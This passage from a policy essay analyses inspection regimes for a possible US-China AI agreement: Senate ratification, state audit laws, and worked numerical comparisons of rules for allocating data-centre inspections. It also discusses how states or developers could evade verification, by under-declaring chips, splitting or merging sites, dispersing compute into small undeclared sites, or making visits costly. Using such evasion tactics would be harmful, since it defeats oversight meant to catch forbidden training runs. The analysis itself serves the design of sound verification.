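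China may still be open to closer cooperation despite these objections. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for AI cooperation with the United States promising. China would probably accept international officials more readily than an American team, but a UN body would take longer to create.

### Supporters at home and state audits

Some scientists in both countries want verification. In September 2024, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing joined others in signing a statement agreed at a meeting in Venice. It called for research into ways to check safety claims made by developers and potentially by other states. Paying for that research would be an easier first step than admitting inspectors, because it would not commit either government to a limit. It would also show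 whether the technical objections are as serious as opponents think.

Politics in Washington may become more favourable to inspection. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale (2026) expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. Transformer (2026) found in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. It judged strong AI legislation much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. However, voters who want their own government to regulate AI companies may not want Chinese inspectors in Texas, and members of both parties have campaigned for years on being tough on China.

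Several U.S. states already require disclosure. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

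These laws will get companies more used to outside scrutiny, but companies have reasons to accept an Illinois auditor that don't apply to a foreign inspector. If an auditor leaks a secret, the company can sue and American prosecutors may be able to bring charges. International inspectors usually have legal immunity, and an inspector who works for a foreign government can go home and report to it. What a Chinese inspector learns about how a model works might also help a military rival, rather than only a business competitor.

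Auditors and treaty inspectors would look for different things. The state laws apply to developers, and an audit mainly checks whether a company has followed the rules and its own safety plan. An inspector under an AI agreement would need to know how many chips were in the building, including chips belonging to other customers, and whether anyone was using them for forbidden training. A developer could pass its audit while the country exceeded a treaty limit. U.S. states also have no power to open federal military work to outsiders or to make treaties with China.

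Domestic audits could still reduce the work of foreign inspectors. American auditors could do most of the checking, as Euratom did in West Germany, if China trusted their records. In return, China would have to offer auditors that Washington trusted, which is hard to imagine at present.

### Getting an agreement through the Senate

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. No party has held that many seats since the 1960s. The Senate's votes on major arms control treaties with on-site inspection have become much closer since the end of the Cold War.

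| Treaty | Year of vote | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 1988 | 93 | 5 | 95% |
| START I | 1992 | 93 | 6 | 94% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 74 | 26 | 74% |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1999 | 48 | 51 | 48% |
| New START | 2010 | 71 | 26 | 73% |

The Senate's 1999 vote against the nuclear test ban is a discouraging precedent for AI. The ban would have preserved a considerable American advantage, since the United States had more test data and better computer simulations than any other country. Opponents argued that small tests might escape detection and that the United States might someday need to test again, and both arguments have close equivalents in AI.

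A president could avoid the two-thirds requirement by asking both houses to approve an agreement by simple majority. Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on long-range missiles this way. American law allows either a treaty or an act of Congress for agreements that limit the armed forces or their weapons, and an agreement about commercial chips might not fall under that rule. A simple majority is much easier to get, but senators who opposed the agreement would complain that the president had bypassed them, and the Senate's rules would probably let them delay the vote.

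The president can also act alone, as Trump did in September. That is enough to set up a dialogue or a hotline, and perhaps a trial inspection at a company that volunteers, but not to force an unwilling company to open its data centre. Even after the Senate had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress had to pass a law to make unwilling companies admit inspectors. A company's voluntary cooperation could also end with a new chief executive or a new president.

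China's leaders face no comparable obstacle. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which ratifies treaties, is very unlikely to reject one that the Communist Party's leadership supports. China's leaders would therefore have good reason to wait for the American vote before admitting inspectors.

The United States can leave a treaty more easily than it can join one. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, including the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. Before the Open Skies withdrawal, Congress had passed a law requiring 120 days' warning, but the administration treated it as an unconstitutional limit on the president's powers. Both treaties required six months' notice. Japan had to give two years' notice under the naval treaty, and building a battleship took several years after that. A country that left an AI agreement would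 already have its chips, so it could start a training run that the agreement had prohibited on the day its obligations ended. A long notice period would therefore be more valuable for AI than it was for missiles, but it would also be harder to obtain for the same reason.

### Objections to the larger share

Nearly all the objections so far would still apply if each country had to accept only one visit a year. A smaller quota would not ease American officials' concern about losing the lead or Chinese officials' suspicion that inspectors are spies. The United States refused the biological weapons protocol in 2001 despite its low cap on visits. Negotiators who begin with a formula for dividing visits may be working out how to share inspections before either government is willing to accept them.

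The division of inspections between the two countries would matter more once both had accepted inspection in principle. The United States would then object that it would lose more working time and that, if the agreement collapsed, it would have revealed more, since no country can take back what inspectors have learned. Opponents in the Senate could also say, accurately, that most of the inspectors were coming to America. China would more likely object to challenge inspections, which its less visible data centres would attract.

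Both governments say they want reciprocity. Bessent told an American audience in November that he hoped to build a relationship with China on "balance and reciprocity", which is close to Xi's phrase. In the missile treaties, reciprocity meant equal numbers of visits. American negotiators might like that reading because the United States would not have to host several times as many inspectors as China. China might prefer it too, for the sake of equal status, but it would have to decide whether equal treatment was worth a lower coverage rate in the United States, which has most of the chips.

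## Ways of dividing AI inspections, worked through with numbers

Suppose an AI agreement covers 120 declared sites: 75 in the United States, 25 in China and two in each of ten other countries. The inspectorate can make 60 routine inspections a year. These numbers are invented. The example also assumes that the United States has 75% of the computing power, China 15% and the other ten countries 10%, which follows Epoch AI's estimate for May 2025.

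The table compares eight ways of dividing the visits. Each cell gives inspections per year, with the coverage rate in brackets. Half an inspection means one every two years. The last column estimates how much of the world's computing power inspectors would reach at least once in a year. This estimate assumes that sites within each of the three groups are equally large, and that inspectors visit every site in a country before returning to any.

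| Rule | United States | China | Ten others together | Computing power reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to sites | 37.5 (50%) | 12.5 (50%) | 10 (50%) | 50% |
| Proportional to computing power | 45 (60%) | 9 (36%) | 6 (30%) | 53% |
| Proportional to sites, country cap of 20, surplus dropped | 20 (27%) | 12.5 (50%) | 10 (50%) | 33% |
| Proportional to sites, country cap of 20, surplus moved elsewhere | 20 (27%) | 20 (80%) | 20 (100%) | 42% |
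| Equal quotas of 20 for the United States and China, 20 for the rest | 20 (27%) | 20 (80%) | 20 (100%) | 42% |
| OPCW's points for geography | 12.3 (16%) | 8.1 (32%) | 39.5 (198%) | 27% |
| Chemical treaty's cap formula | 6 (8%) | 4 (16%) | 30 (150%) | 18% |
| Same number for every country | 5 (7%) | 5 (20%) | 50 (250%) | 18% |

### Equal treatment of sites

If visits are proportional to sites, a data centre has the same chance of inspection in Texas as in Brazil. That suits companies, which compete across borders and don't want rivals to be inspected less often. It also means a developer planning forbidden training can't reduce its chance of inspection by choosing another country. With 60 visits and 120 sites, the average coverage rate is 50%. Any rule that puts one place above that average puts another below it, and such a developer would look for the places with less coverage.

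American senators would notice that their country received 37.5 inspections and China 12.5. The United States received more because it has three times as many sites, each as likely to be inspected as a Chinese one.

For anyone who expects Chinese companies to break the rules, as NIPP does, challenge inspections are a better response than raising China's routine quota above this level, because a government that controls its own companies would probably cheat at an undeclared site.

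### Burden in line with risk

In the example, the average American site holds 1% of the world's computing power and the average Chinese site holds 0.6%. Bigger sites can train more dangerous models and earn more money, which is a reason to visit them more often. Allocating visits in proportion to computing power does this, and it covers more computing power than any other rule in the table.

The chemical treaty already does something similar for Schedule 2 plants, which are outside its national cap. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspectors use their first visit to judge how toxic the chemicals are, how much the site stores and can produce, and how easily it could switch to weapons. That assessment guides how often inspectors return. AI inspectors could likewise use the number of chips and the speed of the connections between them to guide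 how often they return.

Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. A careless laboratory with 50,000 chips may be more dangerous than a careful one with 500,000, and American officials would add that a secretive government is more dangerous than an open one. They may be right, but inspectors can't measure trustworthiness the way they count chips, and countries would be reluctant to join a treaty that graded their honesty.

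The more practical difficulty is that countries would report their own computing power, so a country could reduce its inspections by hiding chips. If China declared only two-thirds of its chips, its share of the declared total would fall from 15% to 10.5%, and its inspections from nine a year to about six. Negotiators should not adopt this rule until inspectors have made a reliable first count, and even then they would need a way to keep the count up to date.

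### Equality between rivals

A cap of 20 removes 17.5 inspections in the United States. If the inspectorate drops them, it makes only 42.5 inspections a year and leaves almost 30% of its capacity unused.

If the visits above the United States' cap of 20 go to other countries, under a rule like the OPCW's, 40 visits are left for China and the ten smaller countries. Dividing these in proportion to sites would give China 22.2 and the smaller countries 17.8. But China is also capped at 20, so the smaller countries get the other 20. The result is the same as setting equal quotas for the United States and China, although the United States has three times as many sites.

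Equal numbers of inspections are easy for Washington and Beijing to explain at home, as equal numbers were in the missile treaties. China would still have grounds to object, because inspectors would visit 80% of its sites each year and 27% of the American ones. The Soviet Union accepted equal numbers when it had more sites than the United States, and so a lower coverage rate. That precedent would therefore reassure the United States more than China.

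Covering half of the American sites under equal quotas would require 37.5 visits a year each to the United States and China, and each Chinese site would receive three visits every two years. With ten visits for everyone else, the inspectorate would have to make 85 a year, 42% more than it can manage. It could make better use of its current capacity if it stopped sending a third of its visits to countries with a tenth of the computing power. Ten visits would still cover half of the smaller countries' sites, which would leave 25 each for the United States and China. American coverage would rise from 27% to 33%, and inspectors could visit every Chinese site once a year.

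The smaller countries would have their own complaint about a cap of 20, because a French operator would host inspectors every year while its American competitor would host them about once every four years. The French government could hardly call this equal treatment, even though the American and Chinese totals would be the same.

A fixed cap also goes out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that AI capabilities change over 6 to 24 months, while the chemical treaty's procedures have stayed largely the same since 1997. If the number of American sites doubled, a cap of 20 would cover 13% of them. A treaty could avoid this by setting the cap as a percentage of sites, or by making it expire unless the members renewed it.

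### Equality of states

The chemical treaty caps inspections in each country at three plus 5% of the country's sites, which works badly with so few sites. Rounded down, the cap allows six inspections in the United States, four in China and three in each of the other countries. Three-quarters of these 40 inspections go to the other countries, which together have a sixth of the sites. The cap also prevents the agency from making 20 more inspections that it could otherwise have made.

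The problem is the numbers in the formula, which were chosen with large chemical industries in mind. The basic allowance of three inspections matters little to a country with 300 plants but a great deal to one with two data centres. A cap of one inspection plus 40% of sites would allow 31 inspections in the United States, 11 in China and one in each of the other countries. This would cover 41%, 44% and 50% of their sites respectively, so negotiators could keep the formula's structure and still get a sensible result.

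The OPCW's points for geography, one plus half the square root of the number of sites, produce a milder version of the same imbalance. The OPCW averages them with a similar score for risk, which would probably favour the United States and China less. The simplest version of equality, five visits for every country, would send inspectors to each site in a small country two and a half times a year, exceeding the chemical treaty's limit of two visits to any one site.

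These rules rest on the principle that the states party to a treaty are legally equal, whatever their size. That is a good reason to give every member a vote and access to the findings, but a poor basis for deciding where inspectors should go. In the example, inspectors would miss more than 80% of the world's computing power. Frequent visits to small countries would show that nobody was exempt and make it harder for a developer to find somewhere to break the rules unnoticed, but these benefits don't require three visits a year to a country with two data centres.

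### Whether to spread the visits or concentrate them

Game theorists have studied a version of this problem, in which an inspector divides limited effort between parties who may cheat. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) reports a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for two parties. If each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, the inspector should spread the effort over both parties. If each extra unit adds more, the inspector should pick one party at random and concentrate on it.

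Both situations could arise in AI inspections. Suppose five of the 75 American sites are breaking the agreement, and a visit always exposes the violation. Ten random visits have a 52% chance of finding at least one of the five, 20 have an 80% chance and 40 have a 98% chance. Later visits add less, which favours spreading visits out. The opposite may be true inside a single data centre, since counting half the chips shows little about whether any are missing. Inspectors should probably visit many sites but complete the inspection at each one.

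These figures also suggest that a cap does less harm when cheating is widespread. Twenty visits are fairly likely to detect cheating if it occurs at five sites, but have only a 27% chance if it occurs at one.

An inspectorate free to choose where it inspects might avoid difficult countries. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) models someone who pays a group of agents and has a limited budget for checking their work. Even when the agents are identical, the best plan may be to inspect some more than others. When half of them are expensive to inspect, the best plan in one example leaves those agents out entirely, which suggests that agents could escape inspection by making it expensive. A country could do this with slow visas, long security briefings or remote locations. A minimum number of inspections for each country would protect against this, which is a reason for quotas apart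 from fairness.

Annual coverage also overstates the chance of stopping a violation in time. If a forbidden training run lasts three months and a site has a 50% chance of a visit each year, the chance of a visit during the run is about 12.5%. It is under 7% with a coverage rate of 27%, and 2% with the chemical formula. As Daley says, a system that detects a run after somebody has trained and copied the model provides information rather than a warning. Later visits could still deter cheating if the site kept records that its operator couldn't alter. Without them, even the most generous rule in the table would miss most short violations.

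### Burdens that follow from a chosen lead

A restaurant chain with 75 branches receives more hygiene inspections than one with 25, and most people would consider this fair. The larger chain chose to open its branches and earns money from each of them, and its customers bear the risk. The American position in AI is also partly a choice. The Carnegie Endowment expects companies and governments to invest almost $1 trillion in data centres worldwide in pursuit of transformative AI, and notes that American projects move faster than those in most other countries. On this view, it is as fair for the United States to receive more inspections as it is for the larger restaurant chain.

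The comparison is imperfect because the chain knew about hygiene inspections when it opened its branches, while American companies built most of their data centres before anyone had agreed on a treaty. This objection seems fairly weak, because a treaty would restrict future activity and the United States would be free not to sign. Companies and their investors, not Americans in general, chose to build the data centres, but that is mainly a reason for the companies, rather than taxpayers, to pay for escorts and lost working time.

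China's smaller share is also partly the result of American policy. The United States has restricted China's supply of chips for years, so it would be odd for Washington to complain that China had too few data centres to inspect. An agreement that froze computing power at present levels would protect the American lead, and some extra inspections would be a small burden in return. The United States would get less for the same inspections if the agreement let China catch up.

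People in other countries also benefit from American data centres. When someone in Brazil uses an American chatbot, the computing and any inspection may both happen in Texas. That is a reason for other countries to help pay for inspections, though it doesn't mean inspectors should spend more time in Brazil.

The restaurant comparison fails most clearly on secrets, because a hygiene inspector doesn't work for a rival chain. A leak would hurt the leading country more than others and help its main competitor most, and choosing to build a lead doesn't mean agreeing to share it. The United States would therefore have a weak case for fewer visits than its share of sites implies, but a strong case for limiting what inspectors can learn.

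### Remote monitoring

Cameras and sensors could replace some visits. If they allowed the inspectorate to halve its programme to 30 visits, a proportional rule would allocate 18.75 to the United States, 6.25 to China and five to the other countries. Coverage would fall to 25%, though the equipment would monitor all year. The burden would be smaller but no more equal, because the United States would still receive three visits for each one in China.

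Nuclear safeguards give some idea of how many visits equipment can save. Between 2018 and 2023, the number of facilities sending data to the IAEA rose from 137 to 165, while its inspectors made about as many visits as before. The number of visits might have risen without the equipment, because inspectors had more material to check. The agency estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 inspector days in 2010, which is small compared with the 14,302 days its staff spent in the field in 2023.

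Inspectors would still need to visit, partly to check the equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests tamper-evident cameras, which inspectors would examine on site. Data centres already have security cameras, but sending the footage abroad would be new. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also describes video walkthroughs directed remotely by an auditor. It rates them as relatively invasive, so an operator might not find them much easier to accept than a short visit.

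Remote data can also leak secrets. In Daley's example, a series of simple compliance reports reveals how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of broken or idle chips could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could store this data and analyse it years later with better AI. Daley therefore wants "filterability", meaning the inspected country can check that the system collects and passes on only what the agreement requires. He concedes that nobody has shown this would work against a determined government.

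If negotiators solve that problem, remote monitoring would be the most useful remedy, because it could catch a three-month training run that an annual visit would miss. It would not find a data centre without cameras, so the inspectorate should use some of the visits that monitoring frees up for undeclared sites.

### Shared funding

A common fund could pay hosts for lost computing. Suppose each inspection takes 1% of the racks at a 100 MW site out of service for three days. The operator would lose about $65,000 a day, or $195,000 per inspection. Losses from all 60 inspections would total $11.7 million a year, of which $7.3 million would be in the United States if inspections were divided in proportion to the number of sites in each country.

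Whether the United States benefits from the fund depends on how much it pays in. If countries contributed in proportion to their computing power, the United States would pay $8.8 million and receive $7.3 million, so it would be better off without the fund. If it paid a quarter of the total, roughly its share of the IAEA's regular budget, it would pay $2.9 million and gain a net $4.4 million.

Compensation doesn't reduce coverage as long as the money doesn't come out of the budget for inspectors. But the sums are small for companies that spend billions on a single site, and no fund could make up for stolen model weights. The main value of compensation would be political, since an American president could say that other countries were helping to pay.

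### Voluntary inspections of small holders

The ten smaller countries could each invite one extra inspection a year, a reversal of the nuclear powers' voluntary offers. If the inspectorate took these ten visits from its existing 60, coverage would fall from 50% to 42% in the United States and China and rise to 92% in the smaller countries. If members paid for ten additional visits instead, American coverage would stay at 50% and American companies would host as many inspectors as before, but the American share of all visits would fall from 63% to 54%.

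Paying for extra visits is clearly better, but ten inspections are a lot to carry out for the sake of appearances. The nuclear system instead eases checks on countries with very little to inspect. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains that such countries can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends many of the usual checks. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the original version suspended too much and approved a stricter one. By 2023, 79 countries had the stricter protocol and 21 still had the old one.

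An AI agreement could likewise give small holders light duties at first and tighten them as their data centres grew. That would free inspectors for larger sites, but it would make the concentration on the United States and China more obvious. Negotiators may have to decide whether they care more about each country's share of visits or about what inspectors find.

### Inspectors from many countries

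American officials would probably prefer a Swiss or Kenyan inspector to a Chinese one, and Chinese officials would feel the same about American inspectors. Mixed teams would leave the number of visits unchanged but could reduce the fear of spying, which is the more serious objection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country reject a proposed inspector within 30 days of receiving the name, or object later with 30 days' notice. Once the country has been told of an inspection, it can't remove anyone from that team. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the OPCW's director can take the matter to the Executive Council. An AI agreement would need similar limits on refusals. If the United States refused 30 inspectors out of 100 and China refused a different 30, only 40 could work in both countries and compare them at first hand.

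Choosing inspectors by nationality is also an imperfect protection, because an inspector from a neutral country can still take a bribe or a job with a competitor. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the OPCW limits its staff to seven years and so loses experienced people. AI inspectors would leave with knowledge that companies would pay for, so the agreement might need to restrict where they could work next.

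### Caps on inspector days

A cap on visits encourages an inspectorate to make each visit as long and thorough as possible. A cap on inspector days, which nuclear safeguards use for individual facilities, lets the inspectorate choose between more thorough visits and more frequent ones.

Suppose an inspection takes 12 inspector days at an average American site, eight at a Chinese one and five elsewhere. Under a proportional rule, the United States receives 63% of visits but 75% of inspector days. A cap of 20 visits would allow 240 inspector days in the United States. If the treaty instead capped inspector days at 240, inspectors could still make 20 visits of 12 days each and cover 27% of American sites, but they could also cover 53% with 40 visits of six days each, or 80% with 60 visits of four days each.

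The shorter visits would have to be less thorough. Four days might be enough for the spot checks of random racks that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes, but not for the most demanding audits that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes. Nobody yet knows how to reliably carry out those audits, which include destructive tests on samples of the hardware.

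A cap on days would rule out the continuous checks in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, since two resident inspectors at each of 75 American sites would work 54,750 inspector days a year. If members want visits instead of resident inspectors, a cap on days seems better than a cap on visits, because the host still has a firm limit and the inspectorate can cover far more sites.

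### Splitting, merging and relocating sites

Any rule that counts sites gives countries a reason to change how they count them. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a plant site as one or more plants in one place "under one operational control", with shared facilities such as offices, workshops and utilities. This definition works fairly well for chemical plants, but at a data centre one company may own the land, another the building and several more the chips, so a government could declare a large campus as one site or as half a dozen.

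Under a proportional rule, a country can reduce its inspections by merging sites. If the United States combined its 75 sites into 25 larger ones, the total number of sites would fall to 70. US inspections would drop from 37.5 to 21.4, while China's would rise from 12.5 to 21.4 without any change in its own sites. Coverage would rise to 86% everywhere, but inspectors would have three times as much to check on each American visit.

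Under a cap of 20, a country gains by splitting its sites. If the United States divided each site in two, it would have 150 sites and still receive only 20 inspections, so its coverage would fall from 27% to 13%. Under a proportional rule, the same split would raise the American total from 37.5 inspections to about 46, but cut coverage to 31% in every country. China would therefore have reason to object, even though it would receive fewer inspections itself.

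Splitting a site on paper is less serious than building smaller sites that nobody has to declare. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their threshold for finding hidden data centres, about 10,000 H100-equivalents, rests on a single analysis and that researchers have not studied active concealment enough. A developer could spread computing power equal to Colossus 2's across 150 sites of that size. This would be expensive and slow today, but if it becomes efficient, as Harack and colleagues assume, a cap on large sites would encourage developers to build the kind of sites that inspectors find hardest to check.

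Counting chips instead of sites would remove most of the incentive to split or merge sites on paper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours monitoring chips because more than 80% of the electricity used by data centres goes to uses other than AI, so a rule based on buildings would cover many that inspectors don't need to see. But a quota based on chips would need the same reliable count as one based on computing power, and would give countries the same reason to under-report.

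Companies and governments have different interests in relocating sites. With a cap of 20 and the surplus inspections moved elsewhere, an American site has a 27% chance of inspection in a year, while a site in one of the smaller countries is certain to be inspected. A company that wanted to avoid inspection would stay in the United States, so the cap would tend to reinforce the concentration that caused the problem. Under a proportional rule, a company would face the same odds wherever it went, but its government could lower the national total by encouraging it to leave. If 15 American sites moved abroad, American inspections would fall from 37.5 to 30.

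Companies already have places outside the United States and China where they could build large data centres. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes multibillion-dollar agreements that put American companies at the centre of AI plans in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Emirati company G42 would run the planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi with several American companies, according to Epoch AI's 2025 list of sites. Nobody is likely to build a data centre on that scale just to avoid inspectors, but a company choosing between two good locations might take inspection into account.

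An AI agreement could count each inspection against the operator's country, wherever the site is, so that moving sites abroad would not reduce a country's total. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for a member's facilities on another country's territory. If the other country has not joined the treaty, the member must take "all necessary measures" to get inspectors in, but if it fails, it only has to show that it tried. A government could exploit that exception to protect a foreign site, so an AI agreement would do better to bar its members' companies from running large data centres in countries that refuse inspectors.
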